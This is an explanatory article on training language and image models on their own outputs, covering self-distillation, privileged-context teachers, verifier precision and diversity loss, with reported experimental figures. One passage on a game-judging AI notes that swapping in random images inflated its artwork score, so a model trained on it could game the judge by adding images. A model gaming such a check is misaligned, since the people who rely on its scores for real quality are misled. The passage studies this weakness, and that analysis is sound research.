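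Zhang and colleagues also counted how many further tasks it took for accuracy on a task to halve. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy halved after one or two further tasks. With the best combinations, it halved after 19, 32 and 44 on the three datasets, and it was still falling when the experiments ended.

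## Self-distillation: retraining on one's own outputs without checking them

In generative replay, a model trains on its old outputs to keep its behaviour from changing. Self-distillation uses much the same procedure to make a model better at a task it already performs. Training on unlimited, unaltered samples from itself leaves a model unchanged, so any improvement must come from a change to the outputs or to how the model learns from them. In ridge regression, the simplest case, that change is a penalty on large coefficients.

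### A gain and a loss in ridge regression

Linear regression predicts an output by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. The coefficients are those that minimise the average squared error on the training data. When data are scarce or noisy, they also fit some of the noise, which tends to make them too large. Ridge regression counters this by adding a penalty to the error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger λ (stronger regularisation) pulls the coefficients closer to zero.

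Suppose there is only one coefficient and the inputs have an average square of 1. If ordinary regression gives an estimate of b, ridge regression gives b/(1 + λ). Setting λ to 0.25 therefore multiplies the estimate by 0.8, and setting it to 4 multiplies it by 0.2.

Suppose the true coefficient is 1 and b is 1 plus noise with variance 1. If ridge regression multiplies b by s, the result is too low by 1 − s on average and has variance s². Its expected squared error is (1 − s)² + s², which is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 when s is 0.8.

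In pure self-distillation, the first model becomes the teacher, and a student trains on the teacher's predictions instead of the real labels. These predictions lie exactly on a line with slope 0.8b. Ordinary regression would recover that slope, but ridge regression with the same λ multiplies it by 0.8 again. The student's coefficient is therefore 0.64b, and its error falls to 0.54. Each further round of distillation multiplies the coefficient by another 0.8.

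| Rounds of self-distillation | Error when each fit multiplies by 0.8 | Error when each fit multiplies by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the teacher) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The error is smallest when the total factor is 0.5. The first teacher shrinks its estimate too little, so two more rounds bring it close to the best value and further rounds overshoot. The second teacher already shrinks too much, so even one more round increases its error. Both teachers have an error of 0.68 and follow the same procedure, so neither the teacher's accuracy nor the procedure determines whether self-distillation helps. With enough rounds, both models' predictions shrink to zero for every input.

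With several coefficients, self-distillation has a different effect from increasing λ. Ridge regression multiplies each coefficient by d/(d + λ), where d is the average square of that input, assuming the inputs are uncorrelated. If λ is 0.25 and two inputs have d = 1 and d = 0.25, the factors are 0.8 and 0.5, and one round of self-distillation turns them into 0.64 and 0.25. If we instead increased λ in a single ridge fit until the first factor was 0.64, the second would be 0.31. Self-distillation therefore shrinks coefficients that are weakly supported by the data more, relative to the others, than a larger penalty does. Mobahi and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated self-distillation progressively restricts the functions the model can use in a version of ridge regression that fits curves.

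### Mixing in the real labels

The student can also train on a mixture of the teacher's predictions, with weight ξ, and the real labels, with weight 1 − ξ. In the one-coefficient example, the first teacher's student has a factor of 0.8(1 − ξ) + 0.64ξ, which reaches the ideal 0.5 when ξ = 1.875. The weight on the real labels is then −0.875, so the student partly subtracts them. For the second teacher, ξ = −1.875 is best, so its student subtracts the teacher's predictions and gives the real labels extra weight. With these weights, each student has an error of 0.50.

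In *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) proved a similar result for ridge regression in general, with almost no assumptions about the data. The best mixture has a strictly lower prediction error than the teacher at every λ above zero, except at stationary points of the teacher's error, where a tiny change in λ would neither raise nor lower it. The best ξ is positive if slightly more regularisation would reduce the teacher's error and negative if slightly less would.

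In 2023, Das and Sanghavi found conditions under which self-distillation beats a ridge model with the best possible λ, and showed that ξ may need to exceed 1 when the labels are very noisy. Pareek and colleagues extended that analysis in 2024 to several rounds, with λ and ξ tuned separately for each round. Dang and colleagues also proved that the error never rises from one round to the next if each round uses the best ξ. This guarantee doesn't cover pure self-distillation, which fixes ξ at 1.

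Choosing ξ requires real data. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo estimate it from the original training set, without having to try many values. Their paper *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies the case where that training set is no longer available. The student trains on the teacher's predictions for new, unlabelled inputs, and the final prediction mixes the teacher's with the student's. The best mixture still beats the teacher for almost every choice of the two penalties. The teacher's predictions and the unlabelled inputs do not contain enough information to find that mixture, but a small set of labelled examples does.

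The one-coefficient example shows why. A teacher's final coefficient of 0.4 might have come from multiplying an estimate of 0.5 by 0.8, or an estimate of 2 by 0.2. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the coefficient needs more shrinkage in one and less in the other.

### Simple self-distillation of code models

Self-distilling a language model doesn't require a penalty on its weights, because the sampling settings already alter its outputs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple, for example, trained a coding model on its own solutions to about 10,000 problems without checking whether they were correct. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, and call the method simple self-distillation.

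That model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct, gained 12.9 points on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. Its pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger gain than in pass@1, so the improvement did not come from giving the same answer every time. On the hard problems, its success rate rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. The other five models tested also improved, by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program, locks and forks. At a lock, only one or a few tokens are right. After "if n ==", for example, the program usually needs a particular value, but the model still spreads a little probability over many wrong tokens. At a fork, several continuations could work. A function might begin with a loop or a recursive call, and each leads to a different solution.

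A low temperature suits locks but makes the model choose the same branch at nearly every fork. A high temperature makes the model more likely to sample other branches but also causes errors at locks. Truncation, which removes improbable tokens before sampling, can ease this conflict. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

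Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.9 and twenty wrong ones have 0.005 each. At a fork, three good tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and forty useless ones have 0.005 each.

| Sampling settings | Right token at the lock | Good options at the fork | Useless tokens at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.83, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.003 |
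| T = 2 | 0.40 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.07 | 0.66 |
| T = 2, then top-k of 3, then top-p of 0.8 | 1 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 | 0 |

Training on samples drawn with the settings in the last row makes a model put nearly all its probability on one token at the lock while keeping it spread over several at the fork. Raising the trained model's temperature then adds variety at forks with much less risk of a wrong token at locks. Zhang and colleagues found signs of both changes in the real model. After training, it gave less probability to unlikely tokens overall, and raising the temperature spread its choices over more of the leading candidates than it had before training.

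### Could better sampling do the same?

Sampling settings produce the useful distribution, so the untrained model might do as well with better settings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the untrained model's temperature. The gain from self-distillation over the untrained model at its best temperature was large for the two models that answer directly and much smaller for the two "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning first.

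| Model | Before training | After training | Gain over the best untrained temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 1.1 points |

LiveCodeBench v6 has 131 problems, so the last margin amounts to between one and two of them.

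A fair comparison would include a two-stage sampler, which is a stronger test than a temperature sweep alone. At every token, the sampler applies the training-time settings and then the test-time settings to the untrained model's probabilities. If the student copied its training distribution perfectly, this sampler would match its behaviour without any training.

One experiment suggests that perfect copying does not fully explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions at T = 2 without truncation, which produced near-gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, but training on the full set still raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score to 48.1%. A perfect copy of the T = 2 distribution, sampled at T = 0.9, would behave exactly like the original model at T = 1.8. The original never scored above 43.5% at any temperature they tried, so the student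 probably gained something from learning the distribution imperfectly. The training data contained so few correct programs that they can hardly have been the main source of the gain.

### What still comes from outside

Simple self-distillation can make a model more accurate without anything checking its answers, but this doesn't show that a model can improve entirely by itself.

People supplied the 10,000 problems, which determined what kind of behaviour the training would reshape, and chose the temperature and truncation. Zhang and colleagues compared many combinations of settings by their scores on LiveCodeBench, and anyone who picks settings that way is using information about which answers are correct. This is far less information than a verdict on every solution, but it can matter a lot. In the ridge example, whether self-distillation helps or harms depends on a single number that cannot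 be calculated from the model's own predictions.

The result also may not carry over to other models and tasks. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), in which a model checks its own answers before training on them, reports that training on unfiltered answers can hurt performance.

Zhang and colleagues measured a single round, while Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds in *SPECTRUM* with a 1.5-billion-parameter code model. In each round, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 291 problems and trained on all of them. In one version, which sampled at T = 0.8 with light truncation, pass@1 on 500 other problems rose in every round, from 37.9% at the start to about 41.5% at the end. But pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%, and the average number of structurally different correct programs among 64 attempts fell from 12.8 to 8.5.

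The narrowing did more harm on a different benchmark of 200 introductory problems, where pass@1 hardly changed but pass@16 fell from 41.5% to 35.5%. A higher pass@1 on familiar problems therefore doesn't rule out a loss on other problems.

Long and colleagues also adapted Apple's recipe, sampling at T = 1.5 with stronger truncation. Pass@1 stayed level in the first round but had fallen from 37.8% to 36.0% by the end of the fifth. This was one training run of a small model, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict the original result. But it shows that success after one round with one model is weak evidence that five rounds will work with another.

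Their own remedy uses some real data, 50 reference solutions per round, to identify which directions in the model's internal activity matter most for predicting good code. It then dampens the other directions while the model generates its training samples. After five rounds with the remedy, the model produced 90% as many different correct programs as at the start, compared with 66% without it, and pass@64 was 72.6%. The remedy did not prevent the loss on the introductory problems, where pass@16 fell to 34.0%.

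### Teachers that see more than the student

A model can also teach itself better when the teacher version is given information that the student version isn't. Suppose a model fails at a maths problem but can follow a worked solution. The student version is given only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher version is the same model with the solution in its prompt. It computes next-token probabilities at every point in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The model is therefore trained on text it wrote itself, with added information from a solution it didn't produce.

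Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this method to teach models new skills and facts from examples. On one task, choosing the right software tool for a request, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of cases by itself and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. The teacher stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. Training on the teacher's targets therefore changed the student less, which may explain why it forgot less.

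When the model learned three skills in succession with self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill as it learned the next. Generative replay also aims to preserve old skills, but it adds separate examples of the old tasks. In self-distillation, the student trains only on the new task, and learning from its own answers and a teacher similar to itself keeps it from drifting far.

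The model also learned facts through this method. Shenfeld and colleagues gave it Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. It then answered 89% of questions about them entirely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning.

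A model can teach itself only as well as it can learn from its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by 4 and 7 points. Students also picked up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though they had been given no text. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

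Evidence is mixed on whether self-distillation reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues found gains in pass@k at every k up to 128. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, cites a test on Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### How a correct solution can make a worse teacher

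A teacher that knows the answer can take steps that a student cannot justify. When factoring 8,051, a teacher that has seen the solution can write "83" immediately. A student has to try several primes, and if it learns to name a factor immediately, it will usually be wrong.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem mathematically. The student can't see the hidden context, so at best it can match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the contexts compatible with what the student sees. If the teacher gives A a probability of 1 in half of those contexts and B a probability of 1 in the other half, the ideal student gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, because it can't tell the contexts apart.

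Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that such teachers can seriously damage mathematical reasoning. They first compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 100 problems with and without access to the solutions. With the solutions, its score rose from 30% to 98%, its average answer shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8.

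They then trained the model on 800 correct answers that it had written while seeing the solutions. Its score on the AIME 2024 contest fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers that it had written without seeing them lowered the score only to 51.0%. Every answer in both sets was correct, so a verifier that checked only correctness would have accepted both sets.

The damage also occurred when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities. Performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher's prompt included full solutions. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

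Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing expressions of uncertainty. When a model writes "wait", it often then checks a step or tries another approach, and a student that copies a confident teacher stops doing this. To test whether this causes the harm, they penalized ten such words during reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter and less accurate, which supports the explanation. But accuracy fell less than under self-distillation, so either the ten words don't cover every expression of doubt or the teacher also does harm in other ways.

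### Which models and tasks are at risk

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same kind of harm across a wider range of models. Self-distillation with full solutions lowered the average contest score of each of the five thinking models they tested, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. It more reliably helped models that answer directly, though the gains were small.

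Their best evidence that the hidden solution causes the harm comes from training a 1.7-billion-parameter student with different teachers. The student's average score was 37.2% before training. An 8-billion-parameter teacher raised it to 39.2% when not given the solutions, but lowered it to 35.0% when given them. When the student acted as its own teacher and was given the solutions, its score fell to 30.8%.

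The harm grew with the amount of information the teacher received, and giving it the full solution did more damage than giving it only the final answer. The harm was greatest when models could write up to about 38,000 tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models often matched or beat the originals, because shorter reasoning is an advantage under a tight limit.

Kaur and colleagues looked for a mechanism using the distinction between locks and forks, counting a position as a fork if no token had a probability above 0.25. Showing a thinking model the full solution reduced the median share of forks in its reasoning from about 8.3% to 3.5%. Showing the solution to a model that answers directly had almost no effect. Simple self-distillation may help because it keeps useful alternatives available at forks, whereas a teacher that knows the solution tends to rule them out.

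This partly reconciles the failures with the successes of Shenfeld and colleagues, who mostly trained models that answer directly. They also improved a thinking model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions, but the demonstrations there contained no detailed reasoning for the teacher to use. The choice of model may matter too, since a model from the same family lost the least in Kaur and colleagues' tests.

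The effect of self-distillation also depends on how varied the problems are. Earlier work had found that it makes models both briefer and more accurate at chemistry. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions come in only six main types, which appear in both training and testing. A model can learn a short, confident routine for each type, and expressing doubt on such familiar problems wastes tokens. Their maths training set had about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used new ones. When they trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, the self-distilled model quickly reached high scores on the training problems with much shorter answers, but it did worse than the original model on new problems, where expressing doubt is useful.

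Repeated rounds can amplify the harm if the teacher changes along with the student. Kim and colleagues usually kept the original model as the teacher. When they instead moved the teacher 5% toward the student at each update, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further. As the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, and its targets then make the student more confident still. Shenfeld and colleagues used a slowly moving teacher without these problems, so this feedback seems dangerous only when the teacher's targets already push the student in a harmful direction.

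### Whether the solution teaches anything

A self-teacher may help for reasons other than the solution in its prompt. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which have a separate thinking stage that can be switched on or off. They varied whether thinking was on for the teacher and for the student, and whether the teacher saw the solution.

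The solution did make the teacher better at solving problems. On problems that each model had failed twelve times in a row, the success rate was 0–3% without the solution and 41–64% with it. But the teacher was poor at finding the student's mistakes. When judging whether a partial answer was correct so far, it caught only 13–26% of the faulty ones, even with the solution. A teacher can evidently continue from a known solution without detecting where the student went wrong.

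Training gave no lasting gain when teacher and student used the same thinking setting. The largest gains, in the two bigger models, came from a teacher with thinking switched on and a student with it switched off. Students scored higher when their teachers saw only the problem than when their teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion. At 1.7 billion, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

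Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the student mainly learns to solve, without explicit thinking, some of the problems the same model could already solve with it. Training made the student more likely to solve problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not reliably help it solve problems it had never solved. The student therefore became more reliable for a given amount of computation.

The context matters more when the model has no other way to reach the answer. A model can often work out a maths solution if it thinks for long enough, but Shenfeld and colleagues' model could not have worked out the disasters of 2025 by thinking, so that new knowledge must have come from the articles.

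## Filtering by an external verifier

An external verifier, such as a compiler, a set of tests, a person or another model, brings outside information into training by rejecting samples, whereas a self-teacher that sees a worked solution brings it in through its prompt. But every verifier makes mistakes, and the learner trains on any wrong answers that pass.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. The verifier accepts a share r of the correct answers, which is its recall, and a share f of the wrong ones. Correct accepted answers then make up a·r of everything the model wrote, and wrong accepted answers make up (1 − a)·f. Precision is the correct part of what the verifier accepts:

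precision = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones out of every 100, so its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 18/26, or 69%. On harder questions, where the model is right only 2% of the time, the same verifier accepts 1.8 correct answers and 9.8 wrong ones per 100, and its precision falls to 16%.

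Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by r/f, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. For this verifier the ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or 69% precision, but the harder questions' odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. To reach 69% precision on the harder questions with the same recall, the verifier could accept no more than about 0.8% of wrong answers. Accepting every correct answer would raise the ratio only from 9 to 10, while halving the share of wrong answers accepted would double it.

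This calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same as questions get harder. They may rise, since mistakes on hard questions are often harder to spot.

### How much precision is enough

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) studied a model that gives each of an unlimited number of examples one of two labels. A verifier discards some of the examples, and a new classifier trains on the rest. The new classifier matches the best possible one if the model's error rate is below 1/(1 + f/r), where f is the fraction of wrongly labeled examples that the verifier keeps and r is the fraction of correctly labeled examples that it keeps. Above that rate, the new classifier gets every answer wrong.

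At that error rate, exactly half of the accepted labels are correct, so the condition is equivalent to a precision above 50%. For the verifier in the example, the limit is an error rate of 90%. The new classifier would be perfect if the model were right 20% of the time and useless if it were right 2% of the time. The change is abrupt because random errors cancel out in unlimited data and, with two labels, every mistake gives the same wrong answer. In simulations with limited data, one weak verifier gave its best results with about 10,000 accepted examples and did worse with more.

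Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer on 200,000 solved examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, counting an answer as correct if its relative error was below 1%. The trained model was correct 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the model's own probabilities often did not identify a correct one. The candidate it rated most probable was correct for only 19.2% of matrices.

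Feng and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on the first model's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a worse model than the first. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. At a looser tolerance of 2%, they report a rise from 67% to 95%. A perfect filter has to know the true eigenvalues and could have supplied the answers directly, so the experiment is most useful as a measure of how much selection can achieve.

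Feng and colleagues also tried imperfect filters that accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model began to beat the original when the filter accepted fewer than roughly 54% of wrong answers. They consider this consistent with their theory. But if the original model was right 20.2% of the time, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct at that point, so filtering seems to have helped before half of the accepted answers were correct.

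### When a stronger model is not a better verifier

Many tasks have no exact way to check an answer, and a natural substitute is a more capable model. Feng and colleagues tested this on news summaries. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 12.5% of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected subsets of its summaries in three ways and trained a new Llama-2 model on each.

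Selecting the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones worked best. Training on the top 12.5% produced a better model than training on all the professional summaries. Llama-3, a newer model fine-tuned on the same task, wrote better summaries than Llama-2 by this word-overlap measure. Yet the summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability were about as useful for training as a random selection, while those to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original.

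Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's ratings favoured examples that are easy to learn from. The selection also included articles that were not in Llama-2's first training data, which added new information. In their theory, a verifier's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and how its errors relate to the generator's. The quantity 1/(1 + f/r), adapted to graded scores, correctly predicted which selections would work better, but calculating it requires reference summaries. The test used Llama-3 only to rate how probable each summary was. Asking it directly whether a summary was accurate might have given a different result.

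### A strict check and a lenient one

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the verifier and kept the rest of the training the same. Their 14-billion-parameter language model wrote a complete project for the Godot video game engine from a one-paragraph brief. A project contains settings, scenes and scripts that depend on one another, so one mistake can stop the game from running. The strict verifier launched the project without a display and accepted it only if the engine reported no errors. The lenient verifier also opened the project but ignored script errors.

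The model first trained on 111 reference projects from ten families of games, such as platformers and strategy games. In each round, it wrote eight projects for each of the 111 briefs. Zhou and colleagues kept up to two per brief that passed the strict check, added them to the reference projects, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the result. They tested each version on 25 briefs from four other families: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games.

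Before the first round, 8.8% of the projects for these new families launched cleanly. The share rose to 13.6% after one round, 30.9% after two and 42.2% after three. The model improved on all 25 briefs. Repeating the training with three different random seeds gave an average of 43.7% after the third round.

The lenient check removed the gain. It accepted 887 of the 888 projects that the first model wrote for the training briefs, although only 73 of them launched cleanly, a precision of 8%. The first round with the strict check had added 67 projects. When Zhou and colleagues replaced these with 67 that had passed the lenient check, 54 of the replacements were broken, and the clean-launch rate on new families was 8.6%, about the same as before training. Adding 67 duplicates of reference projects lowered the rate to 5.6%, while adding only eight projects that had passed the strict check raised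 it to 11.3%.

### The cost of each kind of error

Zhou and colleagues measured the value of precision more exactly, using programming problems with unit tests. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems in a single attempt. They trained copies of it on 1,300 of its own programs, using the same set of problems each time, and varied only the share of programs that passed every test.

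| Share of training programs that were correct | Gain in single-attempt success (points) | Gain if exactly proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain was almost proportional to precision and did not suddenly disappear below 50%. The threshold from the two-label theory does not apply here, probably because programs can be wrong in many different ways. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a verifier with 69% precision would give about 69% of the gain from a perfect one. In a related experiment, training on programs that all failed at least one test left single-attempt success unchanged but reduced the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 3.2 points.

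Rejecting correct programs barely changed the success rate. Zhou and colleagues generated 48 programs per problem and fixed the number used for training on each problem. Hiding 75% of the correct programs from the selection changed the success rate by −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to 0.63, so the model seems to learn about as much from one correct program for a problem as from another. Replacing 25% of the selected programs with wrong ones lowered the success rate by 1.58 points.

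That result depends on having enough correct programs left after filtering. If the model solves a hard problem only once in 48 attempts, a verifier that rejects 75% of correct programs will usually leave the problem without a training example, so a strict check can require generating more programs. Generating more did not make up for a lenient check. Increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32 per problem added 1.62 points when the selected programs had to pass all the tests, but brought no measurable gain when they passed at least half of the tests and not all.

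False rejections do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the model also learns from the answers that the verifier rejects. Zhou and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, a common method that compares a group of attempts at the same problem. They used groups of eight. When all eight attempts are correct, an accurate verifier rewards them equally and the model does not change. If the verifier wrongly rejects one, training makes that correct answer less likely.

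With an accurate verifier, 69.6% of the model's own attempts were correct. A verifier that accepted 25% of wrong answers reduced this to 62.9%, and one that rejected 25% of correct answers reduced it to 60.8%. False rejections also appeared to do more harm on held-out problems, by 1.9 points, but the confidence interval ranged from 1.0 point less harm to 5.1 points more. The evidence that recall matters more in RL is therefore stronger for the training process than for the final model.

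### Convergence to the verifier's standard

Over many rounds, a small but consistent bias in the verifier can matter more than its occasional mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues analysed this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. The simplest case is estimating a single average.

Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and the verifier accepts only values between −1 and 1. The model estimates the average as 0.5, so it generates values centred on 0.5, and more of them fall above 1 than below −1. After the verifier discards both groups, the remaining values average 0.14, which becomes the new estimate. The next round brings it to 0.04. With enough samples, the estimate approaches zero, the midpoint of the accepted range, regardless of the true average.

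If the true average is 0.3, the first round reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.16. The second round increases it to 0.26, and the error eventually settles at 0.3. The true average is inside the accepted range throughout, but not at its centre.

Filtering can still help at first because it reduces random error. Different sets of real data give different starting estimates, and filtering pulls them all towards the midpoint. In this example, one round shrinks the differences between them to about 29% of their original size, so their variance falls to about 8%. This outweighs the added bias only if there was enough random error to remove. With a true average of 0.3 and unlimited generated samples, one round improves the estimate on average if the model learned from fewer than about 20 real measurements, and worsens it if the model learned from more.

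Yi and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in linear regression. Over repeated rounds, the model converges to what they call the verifier's "knowledge center", provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same point. They also showed that when the model is estimating an average and the verifier rejects only values that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without limit.

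Their experiment with handwritten digits began with an image generator trained on only 500 real images. As the verifier, they trained a second network to distinguish real images from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that this network rated most likely to be real, and retrained the generator on them. After 40 rounds, the best version reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17, where lower is better. The same kind of generator trained on 60,000 real images reached 17.56. When they retrained without the filter, the images degraded severely.

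The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, so the samples it selected let the generator benefit from real data it was not trained on. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with weak ones the generator soon stopped improving or got worse. When the generator was also initially trained on all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the generator.

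The generator's loss on real test images, which is lower when it assigns them higher probability, fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, as the theory predicts. By round 50 it was about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on 60,000 real images. The generated images still kept getting sharper. The verifier rated how real each image looked, and its ratings did not reward covering all the ways people write a digit.

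The game experiment shows a similar gap between what the verifier checked and what the briefs required. Zhou and colleagues used a separate judge, not used in training, to count projects that both launched and implemented their brief. The number rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over three rounds. But clean launches increased faster, so the share of cleanly launched projects that implemented the brief fell from about 57% to 34%. The judge was fairly demanding, since it approved only 19 of 25 reference projects.

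A verifier can also reward something irrelevant to quality. The game benchmark's official judge is an AI model that looks at the running game. When Zhou and colleagues replaced plain coloured shapes with randomly chosen images and left the code unchanged, the judge's artwork score rose to 1.8 times what it had been. A model trained on this judge's choices could learn to add images without making better games.

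### When a stricter check does not help

Even a verifier that knows the right answer can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied a regression model that adds random noise to its predictions. A perfect verifier accepts each noisy prediction within a fixed tolerance of the truth.

The noise lets the model learn from examples it predicts badly. Suppose the model predicts 5 where the truth is 6, and the tolerance is 0.5. Without noise, the verifier rejects the prediction, and the model learns nothing from that example. The verifier then accepts mostly examples that the model already predicts well. With noise, some results are close enough to 6 to be accepted, and training on them moves the model towards the truth. Too much noise makes the accepted results less accurate or leaves too few of them, so an intermediate amount works best.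 Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to the sampling temperature of a language model.

A tight tolerance works well when training updates the whole model, the noise is larger than the model's typical error, and enough samples pass. The squared error inherited from the original model is then proportional to the fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance divides it by about 16. Each round shrinks the original error by at least a constant factor. The accepted range is centred on the truth, so the model does not drift towards a wrong value as it can with a biased verifier.

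The result changes when training updates only some coefficients and freezes the rest, as some fine-tuning methods do with the weights of large models. As Sheen and Zhou tightened the tolerance, the prediction error first fell and then rose. The frozen coefficients keep their original errors, which add variation to the accepted samples, and a very tight tolerance leaves too few samples to average this variation out.

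### How selection reduces diversity

A verifier can accept only good outputs and still narrow the range of what the model produces. A test that accepts every correct program with the same probability leaves the relative frequencies of those programs unchanged, but if a judge accepts some good outputs more often than others, those outputs become more common in each round.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled this with users who choose one image from several that a model offers. Each image has a reward r, a score for how much users like it, and users choose it with probability proportional to e^r. If they choose from a very large set, each round of retraining multiplies an image's probability by a factor proportional to e^r. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often, and the reward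 for one is only 0.1 higher. After 50 rounds, the preferred style is e^5, or about 148, times as common as the other, and the other makes up less than 1% of the output.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward approaches its maximum and that differences in reward disappear. In an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object, they rewarded images that a classifier identified as aeroplanes. Within ten rounds, the model produced almost nothing else. When they instead rewarded images for the classifier's confidence in any class, the proportions of the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

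Including real data limits this loss. If two-thirds of the training data in each round are real and 10% of the real images show cats, cats make up at least 6.7% of the training set, whatever the selection favours. With this mixture, Ferbach and colleagues found that the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) extended the model to users whose tastes gradually move towards what they see. With selection alone, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial preference was for cats, the generative model moved towards cats instead. With 90% real images in every round, the ten classes kept nearly equal shares under either initial preference.

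Less real data may be enough if people choose it to protect particular categories. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four of the ten classes above 8% of the output. The four classes each made up only 5.9% to 7.7% when half of the training images were real and evenly divided among all ten. They each reached 8.4% to 11.3% when only a third were real but the mixture favoured those four. These figures come from single runs, and the method requires someone to decide in advance which categories need protection.

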